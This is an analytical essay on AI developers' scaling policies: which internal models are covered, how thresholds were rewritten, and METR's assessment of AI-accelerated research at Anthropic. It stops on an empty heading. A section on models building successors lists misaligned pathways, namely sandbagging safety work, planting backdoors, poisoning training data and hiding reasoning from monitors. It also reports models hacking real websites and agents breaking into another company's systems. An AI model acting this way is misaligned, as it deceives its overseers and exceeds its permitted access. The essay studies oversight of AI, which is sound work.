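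A model can affect a company's research, software and security without being released to customers. Anthropic must include an internal model in a Risk Report if it has determined that the model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of the models in an earlier report. At a minimum, the report must cover any internal model that Anthropic is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Between reports, Anthropic has a 30-day deadline to analyse an unreleased model that is riskier in either of these two ways.

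If Anthropic starts using an in-scope model internally between reports, it must later explain how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. The public gets a record of the decision, but only after staff have begun using the model.

In August, Anthropic described two unreleased models, which it called Model 1 and Model 2. According to thezvi, Model 1 was broadly similar to the Mythos models, and Anthropic did not expect to use it widely inside or outside the company. But Axios reports that staff used Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, and Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2.

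*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post about the report, says that Model 2 was Anthropic's most capable model on the coverage date, although it was weaker than Mythos 5 in some areas. A rule that covered only released models would have missed Model 2.

Deciding whether Model 2 was a "significant" advance is harder. On a general capability index called the AECI, it was only 1.5 points ahead, which thezvi equates with about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. He suspects the index understates Model 2's abilities because Anthropic had not given it a full range of general skills.

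The second result seems more relevant to a rule about internal models, because it concerns the work that Anthropic would give the model. A weak score on general tests is little reassurance if the company built the model for research. However, neither result includes a cut-off for "significantly", so Anthropic still has to judge what counts.

Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates "many different exploratory versions" of models it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. Publishing a full analysis of every experiment would be impractical, and most of these models probably add little risk. But outsiders do not know how many there are or how Anthropic decides which ones matter, so although they can see that its report includes Model 2, they cannot check whether it includes every model it should.

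Anthropic's rule for internal models requires it to consider whether an unreleased model poses greater risks from misalignment or automated research, but not whether the model is better at helping someone make a biological weapon. That omission would be reasonable if only trusted staff could ever use the model, but it is less so if someone steals the weights or many people have access to internal systems.

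Such access can be wide. In an example from the August report, from May 2025 to April 2026 Anthropic let contractors hold 133 million conversations without its biological-weapons filters, The Next Web reports. A policy can thus cover a model but leave a gap in one of the ways people use it. To judge a safeguard, a reader needs to know which model is being used, who is using it, and through which system.

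### Small changes and new uses

Suppose a developer fine-tunes an already assessed model on virology for a week. Most of its scores stay the same, so a fourfold trigger based on a broad average would probably miss the change. Under Anthropic's old rule, the six-month limit would eventually require a new test, and the Responsible Scaling Officer could order one sooner. Under version 3.4, a public release of the new snapshot would bring it into the next Risk Report. But Anthropic would have to analyze it earlier only if it judged the snapshot significantly more capable, and the policy does not specify whether a large improvement in one subject would be enough. The best trigger for a specialized model would be a change in the relevant ability, even if the average stays the same.

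A distilled model is a smaller model that a developer trains on the outputs of a larger one. Training it may take little computation, so a rule that counted only the computation used could miss it. Effective compute is a better measure here because a small model that performs almost as well as the large one is assigned almost the same value. Since the distilled model is no more capable than one the developer has already assessed, the old rule would not require another comprehensive assessment. This makes sense for its abilities but less sense for its safeguards, because a thief can copy its smaller file of weights faster, and the developer cannot assume that it refuses dangerous requests as reliably as the larger model.

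New tools, such as a better program for planning long tasks and running code, can make an old model more dangerous without changing its weights. As written, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy dealt with this fairly well. Anthropic applied its preliminary assessments to existing models as well as new ones, and counted better prompting and software around a model as elicitation improvements. However, the time trigger could still take six months to apply.

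Version 3.4 is less clear about models that gain new tools after release. Anthropic must publish an off-cycle analysis when it "publicly deploy[s]" a significantly more capable model, but connecting new tools to a model that is already public may not count as deploying one. The rule for internal models is broader here, because it depends on whether Anthropic determines that it is using a riskier model, whatever made it riskier. That rule would also cover an old internal model if Anthropic started using it for large-scale, fully autonomous research. For a model that is already public, Anthropic may not have to consider the new tools until its next Risk Report.

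### When a developer says a release is not frontier

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. This could be sensible, since a full set of dangerous-capability tests may add little when a new model is weaker than one the developer has already tested and released under the same conditions. OpenAI may still have tested GPT-4.1 without publishing a card.

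But "not frontier" is a claim about the model's abilities, and someone has to measure them to know whether it is true. The claim also depends on which abilities are compared, because a model can be weaker overall than the company's best and still be better at a particular dangerous task. The weaker model can also be riskier in practice if the company offers the stronger one only to vetted users, or protects it with filters that the weaker one lacks.

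Anthropic handled a similar release differently in May 2026. It tested Claude Opus 4.8 for risks from chemical and biological weapons, automated research and misalignment, and concluded that the model did not advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Anthropic published the tests and the conclusion in the model's system card, so readers could examine the evidence and disagree. OpenAI described GPT-4.1 but did not publish a system card that readers could use to check the description.

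## The argument that a promise about one model does not bind the next

Even when a scaling policy clearly covers a successor model, we may learn little about it from the way the developer handled the last one. Suppose a developer tested a model carefully, added every safeguard its policy called for and released the model without incident. A sceptic could still reason as follows:

1. A measurement is a finding about one model, reached by one method.
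2. A successor may differ in its abilities, training or tendencies, and the old tests may not detect the difference.
3. The developer gathered its evidence that the safeguards were sufficient on the earlier model.
4. Before it assesses the successor, the developer can redefine the threshold, the test or the required safeguards.

The sceptic concludes that a promise kept for one model gives little assurance about the next.

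This conclusion depends heavily on the fourth premise. If the evidence only went out of date, the developer could test the successor and apply the same rule to the new results. The problem is more serious if the developer can also change what counts as passing.

The premise about safeguards is easy to underrate because developers reuse safeguards from one model to the next. A filter that worked on a weaker model may fail on a stronger one that can express the same dangerous information in a form the filter doesn't recognize. Reuse can also carry a mistake forward. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and raised its past rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. The gap is as long as the period when contractors used Anthropic's models without the biological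 filters. If the two are the same, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 while overestimating how widely its filters applied.

### One rule and four ways out of it

We can write the typical rule in a scaling policy like this:

for every covered model *m*, if *E*(*m*) reaches *T*, then *S*(*m*) before release.

Here *E*(*m*) is the model's evaluation result, *T* is the capability threshold, and *S*(*m*) means that the model has the required safeguards. This form fits OpenAI's policy and older versions of Anthropic's policy better than Anthropic's current version, which, as thezvi points out, sets no condition that a model must meet before release.

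A successor can fall outside the rule in four ways without anyone breaking it.

| Part of the rule | How a successor falls outside it | Example at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The class of covered models | The developer does not have to count it | By July 2026, biological risk alone no longer brought an internal model into a Risk Report |
| The evaluation, *E* | The test does not register what is new about it | By August 2026, the company's clearest tests had stopped showing gains in capability |
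| The threshold, *T* | The developer raises or rewords it | In October 2024, Anthropic turned its threshold for autonomous replication into a "checkpoint" |
| The safeguards, *S* | The developer requires less of them | In May 2025, Anthropic took sophisticated insiders out of its security standard |

Anthropic has changed which internal models its Risk Reports must cover. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a report had to include an internal model if the company determined that it could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Those risks could relate to any threshold in the policy, including the two for chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 drops the two weapons thresholds from this rule and compares the internal model with models in earlier Risk Reports instead of with public ones. Once Anthropic has reported on one powerful internal model,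 it can leave out a second that is only slightly riskier, even if both are much riskier than any public model, unless it is using the second model for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

The autonomous replication threshold concerned a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. The 2023 policy required stronger safeguards for a model that reached it. From October 2024, reaching it only led to more evaluation and faster preparation of safeguards, because Anthropic had decided that this level of ability did not require ASL-3 protections.

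The safeguard example is more awkward because of its timing. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard had explicitly excluded only theft by "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May 2025, the company widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 protections. Anthropic argued that the few employees capable of stealing a model made little difference to a threat that involved large numbers of users. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it a year earlier. Because it changed the standard just before first applying it, outsiders can't tell whether it was correcting a badly written standard or lowering one it was about to miss.

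A change can also improve a test. In 2024, Anthropic replaced the autonomy tasks named in its policy with tasks it considered a better measure of work that takes an expert two to eight hours. It later acknowledged that people could read the old policy as requiring Anthropic to amend it before making the change. If Anthropic had kept the original tasks, it would have followed the policy more closely but learned less about its model.

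These examples show that the rule is ambiguous about *T*. Because Anthropic can amend its policy at any time, *T* means the threshold in force when the company assesses the successor. Anthropic could therefore keep the promise for every model it releases while holding each one to a different standard. A reader might instead take *T* to mean the threshold on the day of the promise, which would commit the developer to a fixed standard.

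### The automated-research threshold

Anthropic rewrote two thresholds between February and July 2026, and both changes took effect before it published its August Risk Report. It described them mainly as attempts to express its intentions better. A change also loosened the threshold if a model could meet the old wording but not the new one.

The threshold for automated research changed twice. The middle column shows the wording that Anthropic used in version 3.1.

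| | Version 3.0, February | Version 3.1, April | Version 3.4, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | A model "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate | Same as April |
| Baseline | Progress from 2018 to 2024 | The rate expected without significant help from AI | That rate, and also the fastest sustained rate Anthropic has observed without such help |
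| Cause | Not specified | Automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling | Same as April |
| Outlook | Not specified | The trend "could lead to even greater acceleration" | The trend "seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration" |
| Alternative test | None | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost | Same as April |

Readers had asked whether the February wording meant doubling the pace of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant the pace of progress. It said on its website that the edit did not significantly change the substance, but the policy's changelog acknowledged "some substantive changes". For anyone who had understood the wording as productivity, the threshold became harder to reach, because researchers who get twice as much done don't necessarily make AI improve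 twice as fast. But Anthropic also made the threshold easier to reach by adding the alternative test and by counting a doubling that it only expects. The April edit appears to have both clarified the threshold and changed it.

Anthropic's July edit made the threshold harder to reach, because anything that meets the July wording also meets the April wording, but not vice versa.

Suppose that before AI contributed much to research, the fastest sustained rate of improvement in AI capabilities was 10 points a year. Suppose also that computing power has since become scarce, so that progress would now be 5 points a year without AI's help but is 10 with it. That satisfies the April baseline, because progress is twice what it would be without AI's help. Satisfying the July baseline would require 20 points a year.

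Anthropic considered this kind of case and decided that it should not count. The company wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and if other factors keep slowing progress as much as AI speeds it up, the trend may continue unchanged. That is a good reason if runaway acceleration is the only concern. But in the example, half of all progress depends on AI, and a company that relied on its models that much might struggle to check their work, even if progress looked no faster from outside.

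The July wording took effect a week before the coverage date of the August report. In that report, according to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic concluded that it had not reached the threshold, but added that "we are less confident in this assessment" than before. It probably wouldn't have met the April threshold either, since The Next Web reports that Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. If Anthropic narrowed the test to avoid triggering it, this worked for only four months, because in November the company reportedly told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

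However, Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead also depends on this threshold, so the promise now takes effect later than under the April wording.

### The novel-weapons threshold

The other change, to the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, took effect on 26 May in version 3.3.

| | Version 3.0 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Help from the model | It can "significantly help threat actors" | It can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier |
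| Example of who gets the help | A moderately resourced team with expert backing | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| Scale of harm | "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19" | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Point of comparison | Not specified | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

Here Anthropic made one part of the test harder to meet and another easier. A model that greatly helps a team make something far worse than COVID-19, but only if the team also recruits a leading specialist, would meet the February wording but not the current one. If a model replaced the specialist entirely, but for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19, it would meet only the current wording.

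The new point of comparison is an improvement because, without a fixed baseline, each model could pass when compared with the previous year's model, even as the total help available to attackers kept growing.

The new requirement that a model replace scarce experts is more questionable. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi calls this a reasonable scenario to focus on but worries about considering only that scenario. A model might, for example, shorten a project or reduce the number of failed attempts while the specialist remains just as necessary.

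This edit may have affected whether Anthropic judged that its models met the threshold. According to The Next Web, Anthropic wrote in August that its models may provide significant uplift to relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. "Uplift" is close to the old wording, "significantly help", so the models may have met that part of the old threshold. The old threshold also required harm far beyond COVID-19, which Anthropic's statement about uplift does not establish, so the models may have failed that part.

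Anthropic's plan for models above this threshold is the same in both versions, so the verdict made little difference. The change is therefore weak evidence that the company was trying to escape a burden, but it does make the February and August findings harder to compare.

### A rule that carried over at OpenAI

One reply to the sceptic is that a promise binds the company, not the model. A promise about "every covered model" includes models that nobody has built yet, so a new model doesn't release the developer from it. Anthropic made this kind of promise when it committed to sabotage reports for models clearly stronger than Opus 4.5, and it kept the promise for Opus 4.6.

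OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 described two levels of dangerous ability in cybersecurity, "High" and "Critical". In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The model's system card explained that this classification was a precaution. In September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level. It limited Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and the version for general release refuses advanced cyber requests.

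All four parts of the rule worked in this case. OpenAI treated the successor as covered, evaluated it again, found that it had reached a level described before either model existed, and added restrictions. The restrictions presumably cost OpenAI revenue from security firms that would have paid for the abilities it withheld.

The case also supports part of the sceptic's argument. OpenAI applied the same rule to Astra, but did not treat the evidence from GPT-5.3-Codex as showing that the same safeguards would be enough. This is how a conditional promise should work. The sceptic is right that measurements of one model cannot be relied on for the next, but a promise can still apply to both.

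The framework may deserve only part of the credit. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, so OpenAI had strong reasons to restrict a model that was better at hacking, whatever its policy required. OpenAI also decided for itself whether Astra had reached Critical. Outsiders saw the policy work when OpenAI decided that a model had reached the threshold, but they know much less about whether it was right when it decided that other models had not.

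### How far successors resemble their predecessors

Another reply is that a developer usually builds a new model with many of the same methods, data and staff as the previous one, so a long record of well-behaved models is evidence that the next will behave well too. Anthropic relies partly on such a record when it argues in its August Risk Report that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely.

This kind of inference is reasonable, but a record of a few models can't support much confidence on its own. If none of ten earlier models had a severe hidden problem, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such problems would still be about 26%, by the same calculation as for ten failed tasks. This bound assumes that the next model is like a random draw from the same population, which it isn't if the developer has changed its training methods. It also assumes that the developer would have noticed a hidden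 problem in any of the ten. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

Capability has changed unevenly across Anthropic's recent models. thezvi reports that Mythos 5 scored 4.5 points lower than its predecessor, Mythos Preview, on the researcher-substitution test, where Model 2 later made a large gain. The drop may be too small to mean much, but a prediction of steady improvement would have been wrong for that model. Anthropic also said that Model 2 was a smaller jump in capability than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Evidence from a predecessor is much more useful when the change in capability is small, but a developer may not know how large the change is until it tests the new model.

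A developer can partly address this problem by assessing changes to its training before making them. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is assessing significant algorithmic advances for safety and ease of monitoring before using them in training. Such an assessment could reveal, before the next model exists, why it might behave differently. It is less useful if the difference comes from scale alone, since no single change in method would stand out.

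### What a margin can absorb

Developers can also plan for surprises by leaving a margin, as Anthropic tried to do with its old sixfold buffer. The company has dropped the figure, but in its changelog it still calls a precise buffer an aspirational goal.

Even an accurate buffer would cover only some of the ways a successor can differ. Anthropic measured the buffer in effective compute, a sensible scale for abilities that grow with training, but nobody knows how to convert a change in a model's honesty into effective compute. A successor could be well within the buffer for every dangerous ability and still be more willing to deceive its users.

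A margin in the safeguards is more reliable. Under Anthropic's current policy, as thezvi reads it, essentially all future models should get ASL-3 protections against known biological weapons. In that case, the rule becomes much simpler:

for every covered model *m*, *S*(*m*) before release.

Safeguards no longer depend on an evaluation result or on a threshold that the developer could move. The developer will annoy some users by protecting a harmless model, but it no longer has to guess which successor will be the first dangerous one.

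Unconditional safeguards remove two of the four ways out of a promise, but two remain. The policy might not cover a model or one of its uses, as when contractors worked without the filters. The developer can also change the safeguard. The Next Web reports that Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards on a public model in 2026. That change could block fewer questions from legitimate researchers without weakening protection against attackers, but someone would have to test the filter on the new model to find out. So unconditional safeguards greatly weaken the sceptic's argument for one threat, provided the developer keeps checking that they work.

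### Precedents in both directions

Precedent may also constrain a developer that is free to rewrite its policy. Employees, customers and regulators come to expect what the developer did last time, and a company that drops a safeguard has to explain why. Williams and Freund note that scaling policies have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, so a voluntary practice can become harder to abandon once others build on it.

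Anthropic has shown restraint in some decisions and retreated in others. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi describes an exchange between Amodei and a critic, Nathan Calvin. Amodei listed costly decisions, including very aggressive biological filters, the delay of Mythos and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Calvin pointed to the February rewrite of the RSP and a separate "frontier compliance framework", which he considered weaker because it had no binding provisions on internal deployment. thezvi accepts that the decisions Amodei listed came at substantial cost.

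Amodei's examples are mostly things the company did, while Calvin's two examples here are rules it wrote. Both men could be right, because a company can behave cautiously while weakening its written obligations. Its conduct may be the better guide to how it will handle the next release. But conduct depends on the people in charge and the pressures on them, and one purpose of a written rule is to stay in force when those change.

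thezvi makes a similar prediction about thresholds. If a model technically crosses one but seems harmless, he expects the developer to modify the threshold or find another way to ignore the result. If a model is obviously risky but technically below the threshold, he expects the developer to treat it as having crossed. He thinks that both Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made what seem like good decisions about releases. However, he wants developers to honour thresholds even when they think a case "should not count", because they are likely to find reasons for exceptions when they are in a hurry to release.

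His prediction fits the evidence in this section fairly well. OpenAI added restrictions when it judged a model dangerous, and Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections before it had proof that it needed them. Anthropic also narrowed the automated-research threshold after deciding that one way of crossing it would not be worrying. On this account, a kept promise is some evidence of the developer's judgement, which carries over to the next model. It is weaker evidence that the developer would follow the rule against its own judgement, which is when outsiders most need the rule.

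Developers can also raise their standards between models. Mathur reports that in November 2026 Anthropic tightened the safety and security requirements for training its next generation of models. This is encouraging for the next model, but the company could use the same freedom to relax the requirements later.

### When a model helps to make its successor

The replies so far assume that people build and test each new model. Anthropic's policy describes a case in which an earlier model could interfere with both. In the near term, the policy's threshold for misaligned AI applies mainly to systems that AI companies use extensively themselves. Such systems could have "the opportunity to manipulate how their successor systems are trained and deployed" and could manipulate the evidence about their safety.

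Models already do much of this work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day by the second quarter of 2026, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since more code is not necessarily better code. Calvin's list includes Anthropic's finding that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks. Together, the figures show that a model would have plenty of opportunities for manipulation, though neither shows that any has occurred.

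The August Risk Report considers eight pathways to catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which thezvi lists. Four of them bear closely on successors:

- doing slightly worse work across many safety research projects;
- undermining particular safety projects;
- putting back doors in code that would help future misaligned models;
- poisoning the data used to train future models.

Any of these would make the resemblance between models a problem, because a predecessor might have put its own flaw into its successor.

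Interference with the evidence is harder to deal with. A developer normally responds to an outdated measurement by testing the new model, so *E*(*m*) depends on that model and on a test that people designed. If an earlier model wrote the test, graded the answers or analysed the results, *E*(*m*) also depends on the earlier model. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of serious problems. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss a given problem 1% of the time. If the second reviewer is a model with the same blind spots as the first, both could miss it up to 10% of the time, and at 10% the second review would add nothing.

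Anthropic thinks the current risk is low mainly because its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities". According to thezvi, the evidence is that they are bad at reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, and disguising what they do. A model that can't hide its plans would probably get caught before it did lasting damage to a successor.

This argument depends on the tests being hard to fool and on someone looking at the results. thezvi thinks the claim about covert abilities is probably true for now, but he doubts that Anthropic would notice everything it expects to notice. He notes that its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in an evaluation, including three incidents in which they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. The delay is more worrying because those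 models were apparently not trying to hide. If Anthropic can miss overt misbehaviour, the lack of any in its records is limited evidence that nothing subtler happened.

He also objects that the threat model focuses on intentional harm and leaves out honest mistakes. In his view, the OpenAI incidents showed that agents can corrupt a training process by accident while pursuing something else. A successor trained on the damaged data would be just as unreliable as if the damage had been intentional.

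The policy's strictest response is in its industry recommendations on automated research. Anthropic says that once AI systems do much of the work behind a risk assessment, developers should apply very high standards of evidence and consider that much of that work may be suspect. This is the right response, but Anthropic does not promise to follow it if other developers don't.

The August report also contains Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. According to thezvi, Claude raised the concern that a developer that knows what it will measure may end up shaping its models to do well on those measurements. This criticism is somewhat reassuring, but a model that wanted to protect a successor could also point out real weaknesses while leaving out the one that mattered. People or systems with different origins therefore still need to check a critical review.

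Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones addresses only part of this problem. The Geek's *Создатели Claude отложили обучение новой нейросети из-за опасений за безопасность* reports that safety research is exempt. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to give safety work a head start. But if it covers designing and grading evaluations, a model could help produce the evidence about its successor from the day its own training ends, before Anthropic has studied it for two weeks.

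## A worked case of the threshold for AI-accelerated research

If models help to build their successors, each new model may arrive sooner than the last and leave people less time to study it. Anthropic intends its automated-research threshold to mark the point where this starts to happen on a dramatic scale. On 14 August 2026, the company reported that it had not reached the threshold, and on 10 November it told investors that it had. Between those dates, METR examined much of the private evidence, so we can follow this threshold from its definition to the company's conclusion more closely than most.

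### What would meet the threshold

In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic describes the underlying worry as AI systems that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research, partly because that is easier to assess and partly because faster AI progress could quickly lead to all the other threats.

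Anthropic will consider the threshold met if it determines that either of these is true:

- its models could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five;
- AI capabilities are improving at double the baseline rate, or Anthropic expects them to, for reasons that probably relate to the automation of AI research.

Full replacement still looked some way off in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic grades its models' research work from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. The 26% of research work that Claude "leads" is at AL4, meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person oversees it. Anthropic reported that Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area it measured, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The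 work that people still do may also be the hardest to automate. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR understood AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

The dispute in 2026 was therefore about the doubled rate. Under the July wording, this means double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the best rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.

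The policy sets a different standard of evidence for each part of this test. Anthropic must "observe or expect" the doubling, but it need only be "plausible" that automation accounts for a substantial part of it, as opposed to extra staff, computing power or general productivity. A continuation of the trend must also seem "likely" to lead to even greater acceleration.

### How nine becomes eighty-one

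In the policy's example, effective compute rises ninefold in a normal year. At double the rate, a developer makes two normal years' progress in one. The second year's gain multiplies the first:

9 × 9 = 9² = 81.

If progress is *a* times as fast as the baseline, effective compute rises by a factor of 9^*a* in a year, so doubling the pace gives an 81-fold rise. Doubling nine to get 18 would be wrong, because an 18-fold rise is only about 1.3 years' worth of normal progress (ln 18 / ln 9).

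Making researchers faster can speed up research by a much smaller factor. Suppose staff spend five weeks of a ten-week project working and the other five waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the staff 12 times as fast, the project still takes about 5.4 weeks, so research moves only 1.8 times as fast.

In informal polls, Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company.

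The METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) instead estimated productivity from code, applying standard economic models of how coding contributes to research to Anthropic's figure of eight times as much merged code per person. Under all of the models, coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The estimate assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and Kwa notes that some of his colleagues disagree with him. Even if he is right, output per researcher could double well before the pace of progress does.

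### "Less than 2" in August

Anthropic acknowledged in its August Risk Report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It relied on leading indicators, measures that should change before the scores of finished models do. Zinner reports that the company was fairly confident that causes other than AI had produced the 2025 speed-up. But it also believed that its models had since become a key factor in sustaining the faster trend.

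Anthropic was less definite in the private version, which METR read. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

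The public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But in the policy's example, 1.97 corresponds to a 76-fold rise in effective compute over a year, compared with 81-fold at the threshold, and no danger plausibly begins between those two numbers. A reader told only "less than 2" could equally have imagined 1.2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative and judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

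METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but according to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not. These views are compatible because a crossing can be unlikely but still plausible.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, took a firmer view in November. thezvi quotes her as writing that, based on her reading of METR's research and Anthropic's policy, the company appeared to have already crossed the threshold. This does not necessarily contradict her colleagues' July view, because by November METR had also studied newer models.

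### METR's estimate from benchmark scores

On 5 November, METR also published its own estimate of the pace of progress in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It compared how fast Anthropic's models had gained points before and after October 2025 on the AECI, the company's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

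METR's estimate depends heavily on models that the public cannot use. METR explained that its estimate was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had reported in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 because it included newer, unreleased models. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October.

These extra models also help to distinguish a lasting acceleration from a single jump. The threshold requires a trend that seems likely to accelerate further, so a single jump would not meet it. thezvi notes that someone could argue from the public models alone that capabilities jumped with Mythos and then went back to improving at the old rate. He thinks this explanation no longer works once the internal models are included.

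The result also depends on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR said the gap might arise because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. It might also arise because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case 1.4 could be the misleading figure.

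The table converts these ratios into the terms of the policy's example. The conversion assumes that effective compute rises ninefold in a normal year and that index points rise linearly with its logarithm.

| Pace compared with baseline | Rise in effective compute over a year | Origin of the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9× | Normal progress in the policy's example |
| 1.4 | 22× | METR, with all developers' models |
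| 1.5 | 27× | Bottom of METR's interval |
| 1.9 | 65× | METR's estimate |
| 1.97 | 76× | METR's calculation from the private August report |
| 2 | 81× | Anthropic's threshold |
| 2.8 | 470× | Top of METR's interval |

The top of METR's interval implies about 17 times as much growth in a year as the bottom. The July figure of 1.97 came from a leading indicator and the October figure of 1.9 came from benchmark scores, so we should not read the difference as a slight slowdown.

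After considering the other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true multiple was closer to 1.3 or 3. This estimate applied only to "well-specified tasks". According to Infobae, METR warned that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers work that is easy to verify. METR also thought that progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow. If so, 1.9 times that rate could be well below double the best rate Anthropic had sustained earlier.

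The finding is more credible because it surprised several of the people best placed to judge it. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. But much of the evidence behind METR's overall judgement remains private. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complained that the report "is missing too much", and Cotra herself called for far more concrete evidence.

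### How much of the speed-up came from AI

Anthropic trains its models with more computing power each year, but METR was confident that this growth had not sped up. Growth in computing power could therefore explain the earlier rate of progress, but not why progress sped up.

As Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a burst of hiring, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough could each have started the acceleration, but METR did not think they could account for how long it had lasted. This reasoning is fairly persuasive for a one-off event but weaker for steady hiring or a series of breakthroughs, which could keep progress fast for a year. METR did have data on headcount and on which staff had contributed to progress, so it could judge these alternatives better than its readers could.

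Another possible cause is a change in the kind of model that developers build. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested whether straight or bending trend lines better predicted results left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Acceleration from this cause would not count as automation. But developers were already selling reasoning models well before October 2025, so these models cannot easily explain why Anthropic's progress sped up after that date.

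METR's best guess was that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It called this judgement substantially uncertain, and thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. The exact share hardly matters for Anthropic's threshold, which requires only that automation was plausibly a substantial cause, so even 50% would probably be enough.

The share matters much more for the baseline. If 80% means four fifths of the extra speed, then at 1.9 times the old rate, AI contributes 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without AI, Anthropic would still be moving at 1.18 times the old rate, so its actual pace is 1.9 / 1.18, or about 1.6 times the no-AI rate. To reach double that no-AI rate, it would have to move at about 2.4 times the old rate, which is above METR's estimate but well inside its interval.

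On this strict reading, Anthropic was probably still below the threshold in October. However, a comparison with progress without AI would already exclude every other cause, so the policy's separate test of whether automation was a substantial cause would make little sense. That favours a looser reading, in which Anthropic compares its current pace with its past pace and then asks what changed. AI may also have contributed to the past rate, in which case the true rate without AI would be lower and the ratio higher. Two people could therefore accept all of METR's numbers and still disagree about whether Anthropic had met the threshold.

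The policy's remaining condition, that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration, was also open to dispute. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. It thought there was a "significant risk" of faster acceleration, but a risk can be significant without being likely. METR said its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment and that it was not confident in its conclusion.

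### An estimate on both sides of the cut-off

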